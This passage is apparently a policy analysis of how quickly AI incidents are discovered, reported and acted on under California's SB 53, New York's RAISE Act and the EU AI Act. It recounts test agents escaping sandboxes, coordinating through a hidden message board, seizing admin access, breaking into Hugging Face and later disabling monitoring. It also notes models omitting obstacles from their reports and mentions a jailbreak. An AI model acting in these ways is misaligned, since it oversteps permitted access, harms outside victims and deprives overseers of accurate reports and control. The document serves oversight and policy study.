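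If use of a model halved every six weeks after its successor came out, 37% of it would remain after sixty days, when the successor was itself due for replacement. Reports about the old model could therefore keep arriving throughout those sixty days. An analysis that came too late for the successor's release could still protect the older model's remaining users.

Vercel's sample is large but unusual. An earlier edition of its *AI Gateway Production Index* drew on seven months of traffic from more than 200,000 teams. These teams build software, and many chose a gateway because it makes switching between models easy. High-volume applications on the gateway used more than 30 models on average. The sample excludes people who use ChatGPT in its own app. Vercel also measures usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and produce, so one busy automated agent can outweigh thousands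 of occasional users.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rose from 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 to 29% in June, according to the July edition of Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that they reached 56% of tokens in August, but only 14% of estimated spending. Some of the turnover may therefore reflect customers moving to cheaper models rather than replacing a model with its successor. Growth in total traffic also makes an old model's share fall faster than its usage. The gateway's traffic grew by 29% in June, and at that rate a model that kept all its users would still lose about 30% of its share in six weeks.

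Larger companies switch more slowly. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reported a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Only 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous twelve months while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and 13% said it took almost no effort. A hospital group or bank in the slower majority may run a model for most of a year, so incidents there could involve a model that its developer has replaced several times.

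OpenAI decides when to remove an old model from ChatGPT. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled its removal from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex for 14 October, according to 新智元. That gave the model 174 days in those products, although by then OpenAI had replaced its leading model twice.

### Use before release

People inside a company, and sometimes outside it, use a model before its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* gives the identifier that developers use to call the model, which contains the date 1 November 2025. That is 23 days before the release, which suggests that the company had a finished version by then. The announcement also describes the impressions of testers who had already tried the model.

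The gap was longer for Claude Mythos, a more capable family that Anthropic at first considered too dangerous for general release. Selected users had access to Mythos Preview from early April 2026, about two months before Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those two models are identical except that Fable limits what users can do, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, like its predecessors, only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. A list of public releases would omit the Mythos family, even though incidents could involve it.

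Public release dates can also overstate how long users were exposed to a model. Three days after Fable 5 came out in June, the US government placed it under export controls that in effect banned it, and users did not regain access until 1 July. A calculation based on the June and September release dates would count the weeks when the model was unavailable as time in use.

When a developer uses a model internally before release, warnings to a regulator can start sooner, and the regulator also needs them sooner. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 60 days and uses each one internally for 30 days before releasing it. An incident occurs on the first day of internal use, and the finding is published 74 days later, as in the invented example in the opening section. That is 44 days after the model's release and 16 days before its successor's. If the same incident had occurred on release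 day, the finding would have been published 14 days after the successor's release.

But the developer's staff start using the successor on day 30. If the fault matters inside the company, such as a model evading its developer's monitoring, the finding on day 44 is already two weeks late. The states' minimum reporting form records whether an incident involved internal use but not when that use began, so officials would have to ask for the date separately.

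### Do the same failures persist across models?

If different models keep failing in the same way, a regulator can take its time analysing incidents, and release dates might be the wrong guide to how quickly it needs to work.

Some of the incidents of 2026 support this view. AISI found agents taking unauthorized actions during a routine exercise that ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. OpenAI wrote that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet and had reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Two laboratories had trained these models separately, yet both models overstepped in the same exercise. A finding about one would probably have helped in understanding the other. But the models shared a test environment, so some of the similarity may come from how the exercise was set up.

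Successive models from one developer can also be very similar. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The newer model did take fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

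Abilities can carry over as well. The security firm Irregular tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe vulnerabilities found in the test. A warning based on GPT-5.5 would have applied unchanged to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next release brought much larger differences. AISI's hardest cyber test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI ran all these tests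 with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Even so, an official who had concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that OpenAI's best model could not take over a well-defended network would have been wrong as soon as GPT-6 Astra came out.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular found a large but less complete change between the same two models. Success on the easy challenges in its main test rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. Success on the hard ones rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any in the top category. Whether evidence about one model still holds after the next release therefore depends partly on the difficulty of the test.

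Scores that record partial progress give more notice than pass-or-fail scores. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier 32-step network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's comparison, had completed an average of 16 steps. Pass-or-fail scoring would have recorded only failures for Opus 4.6, even though it was already getting halfway on average.

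### What carries over and what expires

Evidence that a model *can* do something dangerous usually applies to its successors, because developers seldom release a leading model that is less able than the last. They may, however, add safeguards that make an ability harder to use. The evidence can become more important after the original model is retired, because anyone may soon be able to download an open-weight model with the same ability, and no developer can withdraw such a model. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on cyber skills, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that its comparison cannot predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

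Evidence that a model cannot do something is out of date once the next model is released, and sometimes earlier if users find better ways to prompt the model or give it better tools. This applies to much of what a regulator would find reassuring, including a failed attack on a test network or a developer's judgement that a model falls below a danger threshold.

Failure rates also go out of date when a new model is released, and they can rise or fall. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted targets when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards of the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than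 earlier OpenAI models. Both tests measure whether a model respects limits. The most likely explanation for the opposite results is that OpenAI fixed the behaviour it had learned to look for, while a related one remained or grew.

So in September, officials could still have learned from a report about GPT-5.6 Sol what kind of failure to look for in GPT-6 Astra. To learn how often to expect it, they would have had to run the test again on the new model.

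Causes outside the model last the longest. If an agent has more permissions than its task requires, or a supposedly sealed test environment can reach the internet, the danger remains until somebody fixes it, whichever model is running. A root-cause analysis that takes four months can still prevent the next incident if it identifies a fault of this kind, but if it traces the incident to one model's training, the developer may have changed that training twice before the analysis appears.

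## How long incidents went unnoticed in 2026

None of the reporting laws limits the discovery lag. Outsiders can rarely measure it, because the developer usually holds the only records of when an incident began and who first noticed it.

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is an exception. OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline that is often exact to the minute. It includes warnings that OpenAI staff had seen weeks before.

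### Three warnings before the break-in

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing experimental models as agents in closed environments that should have kept them off the open internet. On 26 May, some of the agents got online. Agents had also begun leaving one another messages in an internal service that existed only to supply software packages. Around the same date, an internal team saw an agent using this service as a message board and noticed the internet access.

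The second warning came a month later. On 26 June, during a hacking test called ExploitGym, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about probing of machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

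The agents then made so many requests that the service failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, the next day, told the software's maker about the flaw. Another team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand why it mattered.

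OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They obtained the first confidential data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and kept expanding their access until 13 July. By then, they had run code on 41 of the company's production servers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack.

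Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, whose own agents had carried out the attack, was a Hugging Face customer and asked the company whether OpenAI's data had been affected. The technical report dates this inquiry to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

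At 12:03 on 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, this time about unusual activity in its own research systems. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later. They had no reason yet to connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

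### Eight days or 54

The discovery lag in this case depends on which event counts as the start. The table lists the lag from each possible starting event to the alert of 19 July.

| Starting point | Date | Days to 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| First known file that agents wrote to the package service | 20 April | 90 |
| Agents first reach the internet through the service | 26 May | 54 |
| Agents gain administrator rights over the service | 26 June | 23 |
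| Agents reach the internet again after the repair | 8 July | 11 |
| Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 8 |

The shortest figure, eight days, measures how long agents were inside Hugging Face before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. Nine days is more accurate for the break-in itself, which OpenAI learned of on 20 July. The better figure for how long OpenAI's agents had been evading its controls is 54 days.

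The argument for treating May and July as separate incidents is that OpenAI repaired the package service in between, and the July agents got out through a different flaw. The argument for treating them as one is that OpenAI had trained the July agents while the message board and the internet access were available, and those agents built a new message board within a day of the tests restarting. I find the second argument stronger for a regulator, because an official who knew only about the July flaw would miss where the behaviour may have come from.

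The end date is also debatable. A team had seen the forbidden internet access around 26 May, so if that team's knowledge counts as OpenAI's, the lag for the May event was close to zero. The 54 days would then be the time the company took to act on something some of its staff already knew. A rule about whom staff should tell might have shortened that delay, but more monitoring would have made little difference.

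OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a problem within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, the day of the alert.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but the company made it after learning what to look for.

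### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the company's detection to "earlier this week". The agents had got in the Saturday before, so Hugging Face took at most five days to notice them, compared with eight or nine for OpenAI. Hugging Face then changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed it.

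KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. OpenAI's own systems raised the alert on 19 July, so OpenAI would have found the misbehaving agents without help. But it identified the victim within a day partly because Hugging Face had already investigated and could compare records.

The first public account omitted the dates needed to calculate any of these lags. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long the agent had access before anyone detected it. OpenAI presented a fuller timeline at Black Hat on 5 August, 15 days after the announcement.

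### California's response

State officials discussed the attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is probably because the break-in caused no reported injury. A loss of control must cause injury to meet the bill's threshold, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

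The definition also covers some deception by a model, even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's agents clearly got around its controls, but it is harder to say whether they deceived the company in the statutory sense. A later case looks closer to statutory deception. In early October, as Boone reported, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

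California had no incident report to work from, so it relied on its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation was public by 6 September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which quoted him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Bonta served an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 29 or 30 September, as announced in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November.

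| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 0 |
| 10 August | Cal OES official says the attack fell below the threshold | 20 |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| By 6 September | Attorney general's investigation is public | At most 47 |
| 29 or 30 September | Attorney general serves the subpoena | 70 or 71 |
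| 16 November | Attorney general sues | 118 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 119 |

Counting from 26 May instead, the lawsuit came after 174 days.

The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so the release of GPT-6 Astra did not replace it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, played a smaller part, and the copies involved ran without the public version's safeguards. OpenAI stopped training and running the prototype on 25 July, six days after the alert.

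However, the next generation of models was already running in the same test environment. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. A warning about the prototype would therefore have been useful to the people testing other models in Astra's family, even before OpenAI detected the attack.

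California's complaint accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company knowingly tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The May and June warnings in OpenAI's own report give that allegation some support, but no court has yet decided what the company should have done about them.

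The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure matters more for incident reporting than the Hugging Face dates do. The state says the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

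Other states have also had to ask for information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state was joining a 15-state coalition seeking answers about the breach.

SB 53 did come up in connection with GPT-6 Astra, but over a different duty. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 14 September 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

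### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, the first nine days after OpenAI's announcement. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but they had internet access.

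CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had also confirmed a case. Google's case came to light in The Indian Express article *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

A disclosure date shows only the latest date by which an incident could have happened and been found by the developer. Calculating the discovery lag requires the date of the test and the date somebody recognised what the model had done. Suppose a model broke into a company during a test on 1 March, an engineer found the evidence on 25 July, and the developer announced it on 30 July. The developer would have gone public five days after discovery, but the discovery lag would be 146 days.

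The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led other developers to search their old test records. Several companies' models may instead have become capable of such break-ins at about the same time, or both explanations may be true. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so the evidence was probably visible to anyone who read the logs.

Searching old records raises the measured discovery lag. If a developer normally finds incidents within a week and then uncovers three that are five months old, its average lag rises, even though it now knows about more of its incidents. Regulators who compare developers by average lag would penalise those that search hardest, unless they count incidents found in routine monitoring separately from those found in old records.

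| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Discovery lag | Found in a later search of old records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet | 26 May | One team around 26 May; wider investigation from 19 July | Timeline presented 5 August | About 0 or 54 days | No, a team saw it at the time |
| OpenAI: agents take over the package service | 26 June | Alert 27 June; compromise recognised 5 July | Timeline presented 5 August | 1 or 9 days | No, alerts led staff to it |
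| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert 19 July; link established 20 July | 21 July, after Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | 8 or 9 days | No, an alert and Hugging Face's records |
| OpenAI: internal agents disable monitoring | By early October | By early October | Early October | Not calculable from these dates | Unclear |
| Anthropic: four break-ins during tests | Before each disclosure | By each disclosure | 30 July to 9 September | Not calculable from these dates | Possibly, judging by the timing |
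| Meta: break-in during a test | By August | By August | By August | Not calculable from these dates | Possibly, judging by the timing |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | By September | By September | By September | Not calculable from these dates | Possibly, judging by the timing |

These cases are a poor sample of all incidents because they include only events that somebody noticed and a company chose to disclose. OpenAI allegedly reported 80 or more losses of control to the attorney general, which would outnumber these cases several times over. Eight or nine days is therefore not a reliable estimate of the typical discovery lag in the industry.

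### What a deadline would have changed

The table assumes a law requiring OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt anyone. It applies three existing time limits to each date on which OpenAI might be said to have discovered the problem: 72 hours (New York and Illinois), five days (the EU Code, for serious cybersecurity breaches) and fifteen days (California).

| Date of discovery | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
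|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, a team sees the internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, responders investigate the alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July, responders find the compromise | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 19 July, the final alert | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July, OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

If the clock had started on 19 or 20 July, none of the three limits would have required a report before OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July. Cutting California's deadline from fifteen days to 72 hours would not have changed when officials heard the news.

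If the clock had started on 26 May, even California's fifteen-day limit would have required a report at least a month before the break-in. If it had started on 27 June or 5 July, the two shorter limits would have required a report before 11 July, but California's would have expired during or after the break-in. A short deadline is therefore useful, provided that the developer recognises early warnings as reportable. It is doubtful that officials could have acted on a report that arrived one to three days before the break-in.

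These dates did not matter, because the reporting deadline applies only to events that meet the threshold, and none of these did. The first two warnings and the break-in itself all involved agents that had escaped their limits without injuring anyone. The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By 24 August, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

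### Does the clock reward not looking?

If the duty to report an incident begins when a developer discovers it, a developer that reads all its test logs will face more deadlines than one that reads few of them, because it will find more incidents. Each qualifying incident also brings a regulator's questions and a document that a court may later demand. On this view, the law rewards developers for knowing less about their own models.

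Developers have stronger reasons to look for incidents than a reporting law gives them to avoid finding any. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of the company's own systems. Any company would want to know about that quickly, even if no law required a report.

It is also hard for a developer to stay unaware of an incident that has an outside victim. Hugging Face found the intruders without OpenAI's help, and would have kept investigating whatever OpenAI did. This protection is weaker for incidents that stay inside a developer's own systems, like the takeover of the package service in June, because no outsider can notice them.

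SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, so a company with no means of finding them would have trouble complying. But each developer writes its own framework and can set a low standard. The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois does not address companies that never gathered the facts.

California's complaint treats ignored warnings as part of OpenAI's wrongdoing, and if the court agrees, failing to act on an alert will become riskier. But Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring against the company. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer to investigate less, or at least to publish less, and that could have a larger effect than a fifteen-day deadline.

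Before the break-in, OpenAI's tools raised alerts and its staff investigated them but judged the danger too small to stop the tests, so the company does not seem to have deliberately avoided looking for problems. That concern applies more to old test logs, which SB 53's reporting deadline gives nobody a reason to search. A developer that found a qualifying incident from January in a search the following December would still have fifteen days to report it to California.

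## How long regulators take to analyse and publish

After California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives a critical safety incident report, the law sets no deadline until the office's next annual report. SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer, but it does not define a review or limit how long one may take. An official could comply by reading the four-item form the day it arrives or by spending six months reconstructing what the model did.

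New York's law has the same gap. The European Union gives national authorities seven days to act on some reports but does not require anyone to publish an account of their contents.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

The law lets Cal OES choose whether to review reports from members of the public. That could matter when a victim notices an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July, because the company would presumably file as a member of the public.

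The section gives Cal OES no express power to demand logs or answers from a developer. Because amended reports are optional, officials may have only the original form. They could take the matter to the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas, as Bonta did in the OpenAI case.

Cal OES may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency on the day it arrives. It must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security, but it does not need the developer's consent.

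The section does not let Cal OES order a developer to change a model or take it offline. In November 2026 the Governor of California recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This suggests that officials do not think the state clearly has this power now.

California therefore has at least two analysis lags. The confidential lag, from receipt of an incident report to a warning passed between agencies, could be a few hours. The public lag lasts until the next annual report. Outsiders can measure only the public lag, so a long wait for publication does not prove that officials had not acted sooner.

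### What a yearly report does to the wait

Cal OES's first report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required agency reports, lists a report due every 1 January until 2038.

If reports arrive evenly through the year, they wait about six months on average for publication, and one that arrives in early January waits nearly twelve. The examples in the table assume that a developer replaces its leading model every sixty days.

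| Report reaches Cal OES | Published | Wait in days | Newer leading models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 362 | About 6 |
| 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 184 | About 3 |
| 20 December 2027, reviewed that month | 1 January 2028 | 12 | 0 or 1 |
| 20 December 2027, reviewed in January | 1 January 2029 | 378 | About 6 |

The last row follows from the wording of the law. The annual report covers incidents that Cal OES has *reviewed* since the previous report, so an incident not yet reviewed by 1 January is left for the next one. Officials also need time to write the report, and if they stopped adding incidents on 1 December, the average wait would rise from six months to seven.

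Only reports from the last sixty days of the year, about 16% of the total, would become public within sixty days of reaching the state. Even fewer could warn people about a current model, because part of the model's life will have passed before the developer discovers and reports the incident.

The release dates of 2026 give similar results. Suppose Anthropic had reported an incident involving Claude Opus 4.5 in the first week of January 2026, just after SB 53 took effect. The public would learn of it on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, after five newer Opus models had come out. If Anthropic had reported an incident involving Opus 4.8 on 1 July, two newer Opus models would have come out before the public learned of it.

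A fixed publication date also means that the reporting deadline has almost no effect on when the public learns of an incident. If a developer discovers an incident in March, the annual report comes out on the same day whether the developer took three days to file or fifteen. The difference matters only for incidents discovered in one twelve-day stretch near the cut-off, about 3% of the total. For an incident discovered on 25 December, a 72-hour deadline would require the developer to file by 28 December, in time for the January publication if officials reviewed the filing at once. With a fifteen-day deadline, the developer could file on 9 January, and the incident would not be published until the following January.

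### What anonymising removes

The annual report must contain "anonymized and aggregated" information. SB 53 does not define either word, but anonymising normally removes names and aggregating combines separate cases into totals. Cal OES must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Readers will probably not be able to tell which model was involved. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics, examined the law shortly before it took effect and reached the same conclusion. Readers might sometimes guess the model, since there are few frontier developers and a distinctive incident may already have been in the news. But Cal OES could make the totals vaguer to reduce that risk, especially in a year with only one or two incidents.

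Suppose the report gives only a total of four cases in which a model deceived its developer. A hospital choosing a model could not tell from that total whether the cases involved one model that the developer has since retired or four models still on sale. A researcher would also need the model version and date of each incident to compare one generation with the next.

Officials can still make such comparisons because they hold the original reports. Journalists cannot use the California Public Records Act to get copies, since SB 53 exempts the reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that telling the state about an incident is different from telling the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but it has no equivalent public disclosure requirement for AI incidents.

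According to the National Law Review, the attorney general will also begin releasing anonymised annual reports at the same time, drawn from whistleblowers' disclosures. These reports could reveal that employees were worried about something developers had not reported, although readers would have trouble matching two sets of anonymised cases.

### New York: an office that opens with the deadline

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have much the same duties as Cal OES. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, requires the office to review developers' reports and allows it to review reports from the public, but sets no deadline for either.

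New York's officials have more discretion than California's over sharing reports with other government bodies, and can weigh factors such as the incident's severity. They must consider sending reports to the attorney general. Unlike California's officials, they don't have to consider trade secrets, so they should find it a little easier to share a report quickly.

The bigger difference is that New York's office can, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, write rules that require additional information after a critical safety incident. It could, for instance, require the discovery date, which the basic form omits, or a report of the cause within thirty days.

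New York's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after the reporting duty begins, which follows California's pattern. The report may be more useful than California's because, besides anonymised totals, it must include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and any changes to the law it recommends. The office could therefore explain a recurring fault without naming the developer.

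The office may have little time to prepare. PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation, gives the office's creation date as 1 January 2027, the day developers' duties start. A developer that discovered an incident that day would have to report it by 4 January. The law firm Davis Polk's summary of the act described the office as "as-yet-unnamed". The Department of Financial Services could build a reporting form and assign staff before the formal start, and an existing regulator can do that more easily than a new agency. But charges on developers are to fund the office, and it will probably have to identify those developers before it can bill them.

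### The European Union: seven days to act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a market surveillance authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident involving a high-risk system. Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, those measures can include withdrawing or recalling a product that presents a serious risk. The authority must also notify the European Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted, and must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident breached those rights.

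Adding the seven days to the provider's time limit gives the maximum time from awareness to action: nine days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 17 for a death and 22 for most other harm. All three are well within a sixty-day release interval. No such maximum can be calculated for California or New York because neither sets a deadline for the regulator to act.

Seven days is short for a causal analysis, and the article does not require one in that time. An authority might suspend a system based on an incomplete first report, then spend months finding out what went wrong. Or it might decide that the appropriate measure is to ask for more documents. Nobody will know how authorities interpret the deadline until the first mandatory reports arrive, probably in December 2027.

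The act sets no deadline for the AI Office to review or respond to reports about the most powerful general-purpose models, which fall under Article 55. But the office has stronger powers than either American state. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. Acting through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself, ask the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials could therefore check a developer's explanation against the model, which Cal OES has no stated right to do.

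| Body | Reviewing a report | Getting more information | Acting | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Required, no deadline | No express power in the reporting section | May pass reports to other bodies, no deadline | Anonymised report every year from 1 January 2027 |
| New York's office | Required, no deadline | Can write rules requiring it | May pass reports to other bodies, no deadline | Anonymised report every year from 1 January 2028 |
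| EU national authorities, Article 73 | No separate deadline | Can demand documents | Appropriate measures within 7 days | No public incident report required |
| EU AI Office, Article 55 | No deadline | Can demand documents and test the model | Can restrict or recall a model, no deadline | No public incident report required |

### Claude Fable 5: action in three days

The US government has shown that it can act against a frontier model within days. On Friday 12 June 2026, about three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic then needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign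 employees.

Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. American customers lost access too, although the order did not cover them.

Little evidence for the decision is public. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Anthropic said officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and a non-universal one works only for some requests. The company said the order resulted from a misunderstanding and that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

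This account comes from the company that the order hurt, which had a strong reason to play down the danger. Officials may have had stronger evidence that they kept secret. Some observers suspected a different motive, since the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Without the government's reasons, an outsider cannot say whether the decision was a good response to a real danger or a harmful mistake.

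Officials could act this quickly partly because they did not need a new law or a public consultation. Just Security identifies the most likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department does not have to publish these letters and has often used them for chip exports to China, but applying one to every foreign user of an AI model was unprecedented.

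Three days is also an uncertain measure of the analysis lag, because it is counted from the model's release and nobody has published the date officials first received the evidence. Selected users had been working with the related Mythos Preview since April, so the government could have been examining the same family of models for weeks. It could equally have learned of the jailbreak on the morning of the order.

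Reversing the decision took longer than making it. The Commerce Department first authorised release to specific trusted partners. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the lifting of the controls to about the end of June, and users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said, the 19-day delay resulted from acting before anyone had finished the analysis, but if it was serious, the delay gave the company time to fix it.

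The case suggests that a government with enough legal power can respond well within the interval between model releases if it is willing to act on incomplete evidence. It is weaker evidence that an incident reporting office could do the same, because Cal OES lacks that power and there is no public sign that an incident report played any part in the Fable decision.

### Who will read the reports

Little is public about the people who will analyse the reports. California's portal is on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of Cal OES. The Cal OES page gives no staff numbers, budget, processing times or count of reports received. The centre's cybersecurity background should help it analyse reports of break-ins and stolen model weights. Deciding whether a model deceived its developer requires different skills, including some knowledge of how companies train and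 test models.

Cal OES has recruited at least one person with relevant expertise. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others while at the University of Oxford, and the report lists him as now at the agency. Rishi Bommasani, whose study shaped the law, told CalMatters that how well it works depends heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it.

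A separate statute, also reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the centre to develop a plan for collaboration on AI and cybersecurity by 1 January 2027, the same day the first incident report is due.

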